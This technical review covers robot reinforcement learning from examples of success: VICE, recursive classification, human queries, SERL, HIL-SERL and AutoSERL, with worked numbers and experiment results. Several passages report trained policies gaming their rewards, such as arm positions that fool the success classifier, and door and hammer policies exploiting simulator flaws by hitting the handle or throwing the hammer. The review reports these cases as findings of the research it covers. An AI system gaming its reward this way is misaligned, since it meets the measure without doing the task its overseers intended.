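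The subtraction works if the robot's successes are distributed like the examples. Suppose the robot succeeds 40 per cent of the time and spreads its successes evenly over the ten positions, so that each makes up 4 per cent of its visits. The ordinary discriminator gives each position $0.1/(0.1+0.04) \approx 0.71$, and the corrected one gives $0.4 \times 0.1/0.04 = 1$. But if all of those successes are in one position, the corrected score for it is $0.4 \times 0.1/0.4 = 0.1$, which is lower than the original 0.2. This is because the correction assumes that successes are spread over all ten positions, so the excess at one of them is treated as failure. $\eta$ is also hard to set, because the robot's success rate changes during training and nobody has measured it.

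*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) uses a cruder remedy. It ranks the agent's states by the reward model's score and drops the highest-scoring ones from the negatives because they are probably real successes. But false successes also score highly. If a robot held its arm in a position that fools the classifier, those states would be dropped from the negatives, and the classifier would never learn to reject them. Singh and colleagues also select the highest-scoring states, but they treat them as the most likely false successes and ask a person to label them.

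## Predicting future success directly from examples: recursive classification

VICE first learns a reward from success examples and then trains a policy on that reward. Eysenbach and colleagues' algorithm, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), learns directly from the examples how likely an action is to lead to success later on, without first learning a reward.

### Example-based control

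As in VICE, let $y_t$ be 1 if the task is done at step $t$ and 0 if it isn't. The probability $p(y_t = 1 \mid s_t)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1, which suits tasks with no clear point of completion. *Recursive Classification* (Eysenbach, 2021) gives the examples of judging whether a room is clean or a door is sufficiently shut.

An action often pays off many steps later, so the learner needs a measure of future success. Pick one of the coming steps at random, choosing the step $k$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. The chance that the task is done at that step is

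$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k\, P(y_{t+k} = 1 \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

*Example-based control* is the problem of finding the policy with the highest average $F^{\pi}$ at the start of an episode, given only success examples and experience of the environment.

This objective favours succeeding early and staying successful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mug that reaches the coaster after 20 steps and stays there scores 0.82. A mug that reaches the coaster at the same time but stays for only one step before falling off the table scores 0.008, although it satisfies VICE's ANY query.

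Maximising $F^{\pi}$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $(1-\gamma)\,p(y=1 \mid s)$. But the learner isn't given this probability for any state. It has only a sample of states from $p(s \mid y=1)$, which is a different quantity.

### Labels from the next step

RCE trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to separate state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs drawn from all of the robot's stored experience. Let $p(s,a)$ be a pair's share of that experience. By Bayes' rule, its share of the pairs that lead to success is proportional to $F^{\pi}(s,a)\,p(s,a)$. With suitable weights on the two classes, the best classifier is

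$$C(s,a) = \frac{F^{\pi}(s,a)\,p(s,a)}{F^{\pi}(s,a)\,p(s,a) + p(s,a)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The ratio $C/(1-C)$ is therefore the chance of future success. When success is certain, the ratio is 1, so $C$ is only 0.5.

The robot cannot collect the pairs that lead to success directly, because the photographs contain no record of the pushes that came before. RCE gets round this with a recursion. The chance of future success combines the chance that the task is done now with the chance of future success from the next step:

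$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(y=1 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. This is a Bellman equation, meaning that it expresses the value of one step in terms of the value of the next. It replaces the usual hand-written reward with a probability that the learner estimates from examples.

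Suppose the mug is three pushes from the coaster, every push works, and the mug stays on the coaster once it is there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio on the coaster is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$. Each step further back multiplies it by 0.9:

| Position of the mug | Ratio $C/(1-C)$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| On the coaster | 1 | 0.5 |
| One push away | 0.9 | 0.474 |
| Two pushes away | 0.81 | 0.448 |
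| Three pushes away | 0.729 | 0.422 |

The photographs show only the situation in the first row, but the classifier's output rises with every push in the right direction.

To train the classifier, write $w$ for its current ratio at the next state and action, and $\rho$ for the overall share of successes. The learner minimises

$$L = -(1-\gamma)\,\rho\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}\big[\log C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{experience}}\big[\gamma w \log C(s,a) + \log\big(1-C(s,a)\big)\big]$$

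The first term raises $C$ at the success examples. The term with $\log(1-C)$ lowers it everywhere the robot has been, and the term with $\gamma w$ raises it wherever the next step looks promising. The last two terms are equivalent to giving each pair in the stored experience the label $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$ and the weight $1+\gamma w$. One push from the coaster, $w$ is 1, so the label is $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.474$, as in the table. On the coaster, the stored experience has the same label with a weight of 1.9, and the examples have a label of 1 with a weight of 0.1, so the weighted average is 0.5.

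Nobody has measured $\rho$, and Eysenbach and colleagues leave it out of the loss they use, which amounts to setting it to 1. This multiplies every ratio by $1/\rho$. If the mug is on the coaster in a quarter of the stored experience, the ratios in the table become 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92. Their order and the best action stay the same, but the ratios are no longer probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues list poor calibration among RCE's limitations and compare it to a known fault of ordinary value estimates. Leaving out $\rho$ would cause some of this poor calibration even in a perfectly trained classifier.

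The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the results to the stored experience.
2. Draw a batch of success examples and a batch of stored transitions. A photograph has no action attached, so take one from the current policy, as Singh and colleagues did for VICE.
3. Compute $w$ with the current classifier, then adjust the classifier to reduce the loss.
4. Adjust the policy towards actions with a higher $C$.

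Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network that estimates long-run reward. RCE replaces that network with the classifier, so adding it to an existing program takes a few lines of code.

### What the guarantees cover

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE converges when there are finitely many states and a separate table entry for each state and action. They do this by showing that its average update is then the same as a step of value iteration, a standard procedure that repeatedly applies a Bellman equation. They also prove that if the classifier is perfect for the current policy, a new policy that always takes the action with the highest $C$ is at least as good as the current one.

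The proofs do not cover neural networks, and they treat the stored experience as fixed, whereas the robot keeps adding to it. In practice, RCE also uses a standard technique of averaging the predictions one and ten steps ahead to compute its labels, so that a success affects predictions for earlier steps in the episode sooner. Without this averaging, performance was substantially worse on the pushing and drawer tasks.

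### The same photographs fit different objectives

There is also an assumption behind the Bellman equation that the learner cannot check. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid y=1)\;p_U(y=1)}{p_U(s)}$$

where $p_U(s)$ is how often the person who supplied the examples visited state $s$, successfully or not. The photographs give information about $p_U(s \mid y=1)$ only.

Suppose a person photographs tidied objects. In 80 per cent of the photographs the object is on a high shelf, in 20 per cent it is on a low one, and the person's overall success rate is 0.2. The chance that an object on each shelf counts as tidied then depends on how often the person used that shelf:

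| Shelf | Share of examples | Chance of success if the visits were 80% high, 20% low | Chance of success if the visits were 20% high, 80% low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Low | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.05 |

In the third column, the shelves are equally good and the person just used the high one more often. In the last column, the high shelf is sixteen times better. More photographs of the same kind would not help the learner choose between these explanations.

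RCE assumes that the person visited each state as often as it occurs in the robot's stored experience. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this can fail when, for example, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level but the robot mostly works near the floor. If the robot's visits are 20 per cent high and 80 per cent low, RCE uses the last column, whatever the person did. A robot that reached the high shelf on only one attempt in ten would still prefer it to a low shelf it always reached, because $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$ is more than 0.05.

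According to Eysenbach and colleagues, VICE and similar methods rely on the same assumption without stating it. They also report that RCE worked in experiments that violated the assumption. *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a set of success examples, however it was assembled, as implicitly defining a reward that is higher for states that appear more often. One can therefore express any non-negative reward on states by choosing how often to include each one, but a person who carelessly includes two photographs of the same scene doubles its reward.

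### Preparing for the worst case

One could instead make no assumption about the person's visits and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p_U}\;\sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\,\frac{p(s \mid y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p_U(s)}$$

Here $\mu^{\pi}(s)$ is the policy's occupancy measure over states, and the minimisation covers every way the person might have divided their visits. The least favourable choice makes $p_U(s)$ proportional to $\sqrt{\mu^{\pi}(s)\,p(s \mid y=1)}$, which lowers the value of exactly those successes that the policy relies on most. Substituting it gives

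$$p(y=1)\Big(\sum_s \sqrt{\mu^{\pi}(s)\,p(s \mid y=1)}\Big)^2$$

The sum equals $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}H^2$, where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. The best worst-case policy therefore matches the distribution of states it visits to the distribution of success examples as closely as it can. This is occupancy matching, as in GAIL, but with success states in place of demonstrations.

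If the robot could spend all its time at the two shelves, the worst-case objective would give these scores:

| Share of time at the high shelf | Share at the low shelf | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.20 |

The best policy reaches the different kinds of success in the same proportions as they appear in the photographer's examples. Eysenbach and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a robot that can reach many of the examples will still succeed if some of them are mislabelled. The drawback, as with VICE, is that the robot wastes effort if any of the successes would do.

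Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, arrive at a similar equivalence in a different way. They treat the examples as the record of an imaginary expert who can teleport to a success state in one step, and train the learner to match that expert's states. Their method works offline, learning from a fixed set of recorded experience without further practice.

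RCE also drifts towards matching the success examples when the robot keeps collecting experience because, as with VICE, the classifier's output for a success state falls as the policy visits it more often. Eysenbach and colleagues demonstrated this in a simple navigation task with two groups of success states. The agent went straight to the nearer group when trained on fixed, evenly spread experience, but ended up visiting both when each successive policy collected new experience. They also proved that a policy that matches the examples exactly is a fixed point of this repeated procedure, but conceded that the result is weak. It requires the agent to spend every step in a success state, and at that point all policies look equally good, so nothing keeps the learner at the matching policy. The experiments below all used the repeated procedure, so their results do not come purely from maximising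 the chance of success.

### The experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each. The robot receives positions as numbers rather than images. In five tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts an object, closes a box or moves an object into another bin. In the other two, a dexterous hand opens a door or hammers in a nail.

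They gave the same examples to several other methods, including VICE, Xu and Denil's method (which treats the robot's states as unlabelled), and a version of AIRL that reuses stored experience. Another was SQIL, an imitation method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine that doesn't learn a reward either. It assigns a reward of 1 to every state in the supplied data and 0 to every state the robot visits, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning.

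RCE scored highest on all seven tasks. None of the other methods made progress on bin picking or hammering, and SQIL, the best of them, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. The score for the robot arm tasks was how far or how high the object had moved, so it does not measure how often the robot completed the task. For bin picking, Eysenbach and colleagues changed how RCE combines its two classifiers, which substantially improved its performance.

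RCE was also tested on three tasks with camera images. Two involved reaching for an object, with a random position in one task and a random size in the other. RCE learned both, while the other methods made slower progress. Random sizes test generalisation better, because the robot cannot change the object's size and so could not reproduce any of the success images exactly. In the third task, clearing an object off the table, only RCE made progress. On image versions of the seven manipulation tasks, every method failed, including RCE.

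The experiments compare ways of using success examples, so they do not show that success examples work better than demonstrations. AIRL and SQIL were designed to learn from demonstrations, but here they received only success states. Comparing the two kinds of data would require training these methods on demonstrations.

The examples also contained more than the finished job:

| Task | How Eysenbach and colleagues made the success examples |
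|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Opened the drawer and placed the gripper on its handle |
| Push a puck | Moved the puck and placed the gripper against it |
| Lift an object | Raised the object and placed it inside the gripper |
| Close a box | Put the lid on the box and the lid's handle inside the gripper |
| Move an object to another bin | Put the object in the bin and inside the gripper |
| Open a door, hammer a nail | Took random states from the last 50 steps of existing demonstrations |
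| Clear the table, from images | Deleted the object from the scene and put the gripper at a random position |

In the first five tasks, the examples show where the robot's gripper should be, which is a useful hint because the robot must first learn to bring the gripper to the object. A person's photograph of an open drawer would not include this hint. For the door and the hammer, somebody had to demonstrate the task before there were any examples. Clearing the table is the only one of these tasks where the examples show the result without showing anything about how to achieve it.

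*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on RCE's lead over SQIL. Eysenbach and colleagues had used predictions ten steps ahead for RCE but not for SQIL. When Ablett and colleagues added them to SQIL in the original code, the two methods performed almost identically. When they also restored SQIL's original squared-error loss, SQIL did better than RCE. Ablett and colleagues built their own method on SQIL, so they had some interest in this result, but it is hard to dispute because they reran the original code. It suggests that RCE's particular weights and labels matter less than its inventors thought. It is not evidence against learning future success without a separate reward, because SQIL does that too.

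They also found that policies can score highly on the door and hammer tasks by behaving oddly. Their own trained policies hit the door handle without grasping it and threw the hammer, exploiting simulator flaws in ways that would almost certainly damage real equipment.

### Why whole demonstrations make poor success examples

In one ablation experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with states drawn at random from whole expert demonstrations. Both RCE and SQIL performed worse, even though SQIL was designed for such data. They suggest that SQIL may be solving a version of example-based control.

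For example, suppose the supplied states in the chain of pushes are spread evenly over all four positions, from three pushes away to the coaster itself, and so is the robot's experience. Every position then has the same share of both sets of data, so RCE assigns the same chance of success to all of them. A mug at the starting position scores as well as one on the coaster, so RCE doesn't favor pushing it.

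Ablett and colleagues saw a similar effect on two difficult block tasks, unstacking and restacking blocks and inserting one into a tight slot. Adding 200 states from expert trajectories to the success examples lowered the learner's best performance. They attribute this to the learner receiving as much reward for reaching an intermediate state as for finishing, even if it could not then reach a good final state from there.

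Both experiments show that treating every state in a demonstration as a success is harmful. Demonstrations can still contain at least as much useful information as success examples, because the last state of each demonstration is itself a success example, and the earlier states can help a method that does not treat them as successes.

### Methods since 2021

False successes can occur even without a learned reward, because the network that predicts future success can also overrate unfamiliar states. Ablett and colleagues observed this when they had a robot practise simpler skills, such as reaching and grasping, alongside the main task. The more varied experience led the network to assign some unfamiliar states higher values than the success examples. The policy then steered the robot toward those states, so it grasped two blocks at once or nearly inserted the wrong one. To address this, they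 penalise any value above the average value of the success examples.

With the practice tasks and the penalty, a real robot arm took about 100 minutes to learn to open a drawer and about 200 to learn to open a door, while SQIL alone learned neither. Each task used 50 examples, and collecting all the examples for both tasks and the practice tasks took less than a minute. All of these experiments used numerical positions rather than images.

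Hatch and colleagues replace the recursion with a model of where actions lead. They train a function $f(s,a,s_f)$ on recorded trajectories to distinguish states that followed a given state and action from states drawn at random. The optimal $f$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the future state $s_f$ becomes after $(s,a)$. Averaging $e^f$ over the success examples gives the value of the action up to a constant factor, because an action is good if it makes those example states more likely.

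This method works offline and from images. On a block-pushing task, it did as well with one success example as with 200, whereas a method that learned a reward did worse as the number of examples fell. When the gripper hid the block from the camera, it succeeded 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.9 per cent for the reward-learning method. However, the values describe the policy that recorded the data, so the learner improves on that policy only once and may remain much worse than the best one. In the main experiments, between 45 and 50 per cent of the recorded attempts succeeded, but the method still matched or beat its competitors on data with success rates of 8 to 12 per cent.

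A related approach learns online from a single success state. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024), a simulated robot received one observation of a block in the left-hand bin and no reward. Before it ever put the block in the bin, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up. According to the paper, no clear theory explains why this works so well. The approach doesn't always work. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it on nine simulated tasks, and the standard version never reached the goal in a maze for a humanoid body. The paper's new method did reach it, and had a higher final success rate than the standard version on seven of the nine tasks.

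Much recent work on robots has replaced photographs of success with labels for whether each of the robot's own attempts succeeded. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) trains a large model that controls a robot from images and text instructions. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, using only these labels. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. On the chain of pushes, the values for the positions off the coaster would be −1, −2 and −3, the same ranking RCE gives.

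*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) is closer to RCE in what it predicts. It learns a probability of success at every step from the final outcomes of good and bad attempts, with no expert demonstrations. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) keeps the plain outcome reward and adds a bonus for staying close to the robot's earlier successful attempts and away from its failures. The bonus makes learning much faster, and in deterministic environments it provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

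Labelled attempts also remove the ambiguity about the shelves. If the robot has put an object on the low shelf a hundred times and the person accepted the result ninety times, the chance of success there is about 0.9, regardless of how often the person used that shelf. But a person or program has to judge every attempt, and the robot can learn little from the labels about how to succeed until it has succeeded at least once.

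## Collecting examples and labels, and getting exploration started

Someone who wants a robot to learn from examples of success has to decide what to photograph and how the robot will succeed for the first time. VICE and recursive classification don't specify either, and a bad choice on either can prevent the robot from learning at all.

### One goal image or a varied set

The easiest way to specify a task is with a single picture of the desired outcome. *Goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ that takes a goal state $g$ as an extra input and earns reward when the current state matches $g$. Almost any attempt is useful for training. If the goal was to put a mug on a coaster, an attempt that leaves it at the left edge of the table has failed, but it still shows how to get a mug to the left edge. The learner can relabel the attempt with that goal and train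 on it, long before the mug gets near the coaster.

Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Singh and colleagues' robot experiments used images of 84 by 84 pixels. If the mug covers 150 of those pixels and the arm covers 1,000, a pixel-by-pixel comparison gives the robot far more credit for matching the arm's position in the photograph than for matching the mug's. Better ways of comparing images reduce this problem, but as with the mug's handle, one photograph can't show which details matter.

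A varied set of success images can let the robot choose among several acceptable outcomes. In the bookshelf task, the robot starts with a book in its gripper and must put it into an empty slot. The success images showed the book in more than one slot, and the trained robot usually chose the slot nearest to where its arm had started. Singh and colleagues explain that this choice maximises the reward from the classifier. They argue that a robot given a single goal image would always go to the slot in that image, wherever its arm started. This seems right, though it is an argument and not an experimental result.

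Given photographs of two slots, a goal-conditioned learner could partly solve this by estimating how quickly it can reach each one and heading for the closer. But it would ignore a third slot that wasn't photographed. A classifier might recognise the third slot as a success because it generalises from its examples, but the same generalisation also makes it label some failures as successes.

One picture is enough when the exact arrangement matters, as with a part that has to sit in a jig, or when the state contains only a few relevant numbers. For most household tasks seen through a camera, a set of pictures is safer. The person should vary details that don't matter, such as the handle, the lighting and the position of the arm, while keeping whatever defines success fixed. It also helps to decide which borderline cases count as success before taking any photographs. For example, Singh and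 colleagues required the mug to be completely within the coaster.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

VICE usually needs tens of thousands of success images, more than most people would take. Singh and colleagues start with 80 per task on the real robot, or 10 in simulation, and have a person answer questions during training. Their method, VICE-RAQ (RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries), uses the same training loop as VICE, with the robot's own states as negatives. At fixed intervals, a person also looks at the state with the highest score since the last question and says whether the task is done. If it is, the image is added to the success examples.

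A more common rule in active learning is to request a label for the state the classifier is least sure of, the one scored closest to 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. Suppose that since the last query, most images have shown the mug far from the coaster and scored about 0.01. A few with the mug at the coaster's edge scored 0.5, and one in which the arm hid the mug scored 0.97. Under the uncertainty rule, the user labels an image of the mug at the edge. That label makes the classifier more accurate, but the robot would not have settled on that state anyway, because another state scored higher. Under the highest-score rule, the user labels the image with the hidden mug, the state the policy was moving toward.

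Only states with high scores can be false successes, so asking about these states is most likely to reveal one. The rule also avoids questions about obvious failures, which the robot produces in large numbers on its own.

This reasoning fits plain RAQ, which leaves out VICE, better than it fits the full method. In plain RAQ, the classifier learns only from labelled states, so a "no" gives it a new negative example. In VICE-RAQ, the state is already among the negatives, so a "no" changes nothing and any benefit from the questions must come from the "yes" answers.

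Those answers partly correct VICE's tendency to treat the robot's successes as failures. In the earlier example, the robot has learned one of ten positions on the coaster and spends 40 per cent of its time there. If 8 of the 80 photographs show that position, its best score is 0.2. If a person then confirms the position 25 times, it makes up 33 of 105 examples, and its best score rises to about 0.44. The confirmed images also come from the robot's own camera, with the arm in view and the same light as in the negatives.

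However, under this rule the robot never asks about a success that scores low. If every photograph shows the handle on the left, a mug with its handle on the right may score 0.05, so the robot would not ask about it. Asking questions can therefore make up for having few examples, but not easily for a lack of variety among them.

### What the questions achieved on a real robot

Singh and colleagues compared four methods on their three real tasks. In one of them, the fixed classifier, the policy learned to exploit the reward. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

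| | Pushing a mug | Draping a cloth | Shelving a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Training time | About 90 minutes | About 4 hours | About 3 hours |
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAQ without VICE | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE without questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person labelled fewer than one state in 200. The answers took little effort, but somebody had to be available every two to five minutes for up to four hours. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier method that learned from human preferences between pairs of attempts and needed about a thousand answers, even in simulation. Pairs of attempts are also hard to compare early in training, when both may be equally bad.

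The combination clearly did best, but the differences between the other methods are less certain. A policy that succeeds 75 per cent of the time still has about a one in eighteen chance of completing ten trials in a row. Results also varied a lot between training runs. VICE without questions solved the pushing task in all five simulated runs but never solved it on the real robot.

Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for draping a cloth over a box, based on the distance between the robot's hand and its target position. The hand moved to the target in a straight line, but the cloth did not end up over the box. No straight-line movement solves this task, so the distance reward worked less well than a learned reward based on how the cloth looked.

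### The two jobs of a demonstration

In all of these tasks, the robot started fairly close to success. It began the draping task holding the cloth above the box, and the shelving task holding the book. In a simulated door-opening task, the arm had a hook for the handle, and in half of the attempts the door could start ajar. Even so, training with the true reward, given only for success, failed in four of five runs on the door task.

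In most tasks, the robot starts further from success. If a task needs ten correct moves in a row and the robot picks each one at random from six directions, it would succeed about once in 60 million attempts. A learned reward may increase as the robot gets closer to success and give it some guidance, but VICE does not guarantee this.

A demonstration can fill the gap because it shows one way to reach the goal, as well as indicating what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation rely on the demonstration to indicate what the person wants, so its flaws can end up in the reward. If success examples define the reward instead, the demonstration only has to show a way to succeed, and it can be slow, clumsy or roundabout.

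Several recent robot systems work this way. They usually add the demonstrations to the learner's stored experience and draw half of every training batch from them. The reward at the end of each demonstration then raises the predicted value of the steps before it, as in RCE's chain of pushes, so the robot soon has value estimates for a whole route to success that it has never taken. The reward doesn't require the robot to follow that route, so it can leave wherever it finds something better.

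### Systems that start from a few demonstrations

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package for training real robots in this way. A person first steers the arm through the task 20 times with a 3D mouse, and the robot then improves through reinforcement learning. With rewards from a success classifier, the robot learned to route a cable into a clip in 31 minutes and to move an object between two bins in 105 minutes. The third main task, inserting a component into a circuit board, took 20 minutes and used a hand-written reward based on the position of the robot's hand. The final policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

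Policies trained only to copy 100 expert demonstrations, five times as many as SERL used, succeeded between a tenth and three-fifths as often as SERL. Luo and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone were not enough. A group at another university later set up the software in less than three hours and trained a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes. The policy again used 20 demonstrations and succeeded in all 100 trials.

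In the object-moving task, the object has to go back after each attempt, so SERL trains one policy to do the task and another to undo it. Each policy has its own reward, so a person who wants to avoid resetting the scene by hand has to specify what both the starting and finished arrangements look like.

HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL, adds human corrections during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to harder tasks such as assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Setting up a task has three stages:

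1. Steer the robot through the task about ten times to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, then train a classifier on them. Collecting the images takes about five minutes.
2. Record 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. Start training, with the classifier giving a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

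The system stores the corrections with the demonstrations, and the person intervenes less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that complete the task. Such interventions make the learner overestimate the value of its own actions, especially early on, and can destabilise training.

HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent success on every task, while cloning from the same amount of human data averaged 49.7 per cent. Its attempts were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but the timing belt, on which cloning succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, took 6. One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because a person can't usefully intervene during a whip stroke.

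The classifier's accuracy is usually above 95 per cent on a test set, but always answering "failure" would be right 83 per cent of the time if the test set has the same mix of images as the training set. Small error rates also add up over an attempt. If a robot makes ten decisions a second, the classifier judges 100 images in a ten-second attempt. If it wrongly reported success on 1 per cent of failure images, independently each time, 63 per cent of failed attempts would earn at least one reward. Real errors cluster in similar images, so the true figure would be lower.

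HIL-SERL's good results may seem surprising, given how badly the fixed classifier did in Singh and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the demonstrations and corrections keep the robot near states the classifier saw in training, so the robot is less likely to find a strange arm position that fools the classifier. Luo and colleagues also collect extra images when they notice the classifier making mistakes. Both may help, but the success rates alone don't show how much each contributes.

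The success images in HIL-SERL also come from a person steering the robot through the task. This loses one of the main advantages of success examples, which is that they can come from someone who can't operate the robot. Recent work still requires a person who can. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, begins each task with 20 successful demonstrations and continues with human corrections.

### Getting by with one demonstration

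In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the person who makes corrections with a set of rules. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a section of a single recorded demonstration, and shifts that section forward as the attempt proceeds. If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the section, and that point lies ahead, the system steers the hand back. If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The guidance stops permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

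AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials of each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, succeeded in 0 to 20 of 50 trials per task. Part of this gap comes from how long Liu and colleagues trained SERL. They gave it eight minutes on the two insertion tasks, while its developers had needed about 20 minutes for similar work. The comparison with HIL-SERL is more informative because it measures how long each system took to reach 50 out of 50. AutoSERL was at least as fast on five of the six tasks, without human corrections.

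The guidance has to end at some point. On the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then got worse if the guidance continued. On plug insertion, a deliberately poor demonstration took 99 steps, and the trained policy took 54. The discount factor gave the robot a reason to find a shortcut. At the 0.97 that Liu and colleagues used, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.05 at the start if it comes on the 99th step and about 0.20 if it comes on the 54th.

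The person may still have a lot to do even if they give only one demonstration. Liu and colleagues labelled success by hand, so their experiments do not show whether the method would work with a classifier that makes mistakes. The main comparisons also used the same starting arrangement every time.

| System | Source of the reward | Demonstrations per task | Other help during training |
|---|---|---|---|
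| VICE-RAQ | 80 success images and the robot's own states | None | 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers |
| SERL | Success classifier in two tasks, hand-written in one | 20 | None for the object-moving task, which also learns to reset itself |
| HIL-SERL | Classifier trained on about 200 successes and 1,000 failures | 20 to 30 | Corrections, except in the Jenga task |
| AutoSERL | A person's labels | 1 | Automatic guidance |

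### Exploring without a demonstration

One way to do without demonstrations is to reward the robot for visiting places where the classifier has little evidence. Li and colleagues do this with the cautious classifier described earlier, in a method they call MURAL. For a state that appears in none of the success examples, the idealised score is $1/(N+2)$, where $N$ is the number of visits:

| Visits without success | Score |
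|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.0098 |

A new state therefore gives a high reward at first and a lower one each time the robot returns. In the idealised case, this encourages the robot to keep moving outwards until it finds a success state, which gives a higher reward. Computing the reward exactly would require refitting the classifier twice for every state, once with each label. Li and colleagues avoid this by training a network in advance to adapt quickly to a new label. They use the probability itself as the reward, not its logarithm.

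The bonus does not distinguish promising new states from useless ones. On a table with one mug, there may be too few kinds of state for this to matter. In a cluttered kitchen, the robot could spend a long time on new arrangements of cutlery unless the network treats them as similar.

Another way is to change where the attempts begin. If the mug starts one push from the coaster, random movement will soon put it on the coaster. Once the robot can succeed from one push away, it can learn to succeed from two. Anyone who arranges the scene for a success photograph can also nudge the mug off the coaster to set up such a start.

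Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea on a large scale in simulation. The user names the object to move, its goal positions and the robot's working area. A program then generates four kinds of starting state:

- the object on the table and the robot's hand somewhere else;
- the hand next to the object, about to touch it;
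- the object in the robot's grip, at a random point in the air;
- the object at or near the goal, for example a peg partly in its hole.

The program does not order or connect these states. The robot first learned to succeed from near the goal, then from further and further away. When the simulator supplied positions, the policies for inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and inserting a drawer succeeded 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Competing methods given 100 demonstrations struggled when the starting positions varied widely.

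Yin and colleagues then used 80,000 simulated attempts to train policies that work from camera images, and ran these policies on a real robot without further training. The policies succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the peg, 56 per cent with the table leg and 15 per cent with the drawer. A policy cloned from 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2 per cent of the time on each task.

These results show that varied starting states can replace demonstrations, but they don't show that success examples are enough on their own. The reward also includes terms for moving the hand towards the object and the object towards its goal, which require knowing where the hand and object are. A simulator can also place a table leg in mid-air any number of times, but on a real robot somebody has to arrange the starting states.

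### Dense rewards from the robot's own attempts

Once a robot succeeds occasionally, its own attempts contain information about intermediate states. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* uses these attempts to train a model, eVTA₀, that predicts the chance of eventual success from a description of the task and the most recent images. At the end of an attempt, the target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At every earlier step, the target is the model's prediction one step later. If the model predicts 0.3 at one step and 0.8 at the next, training moves the 0.3 towards 0.8.

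The reward at each step is the predicted probability minus one. Without the subtraction, the robot could get more reward by taking longer, as it could with GAIL's positive reward. A hundred steps at a probability of 0.5 would add up to 50, while twenty steps at 0.8 would add up to 16. With the subtraction, the totals are −50 and −4, so the shorter attempt has the higher total.

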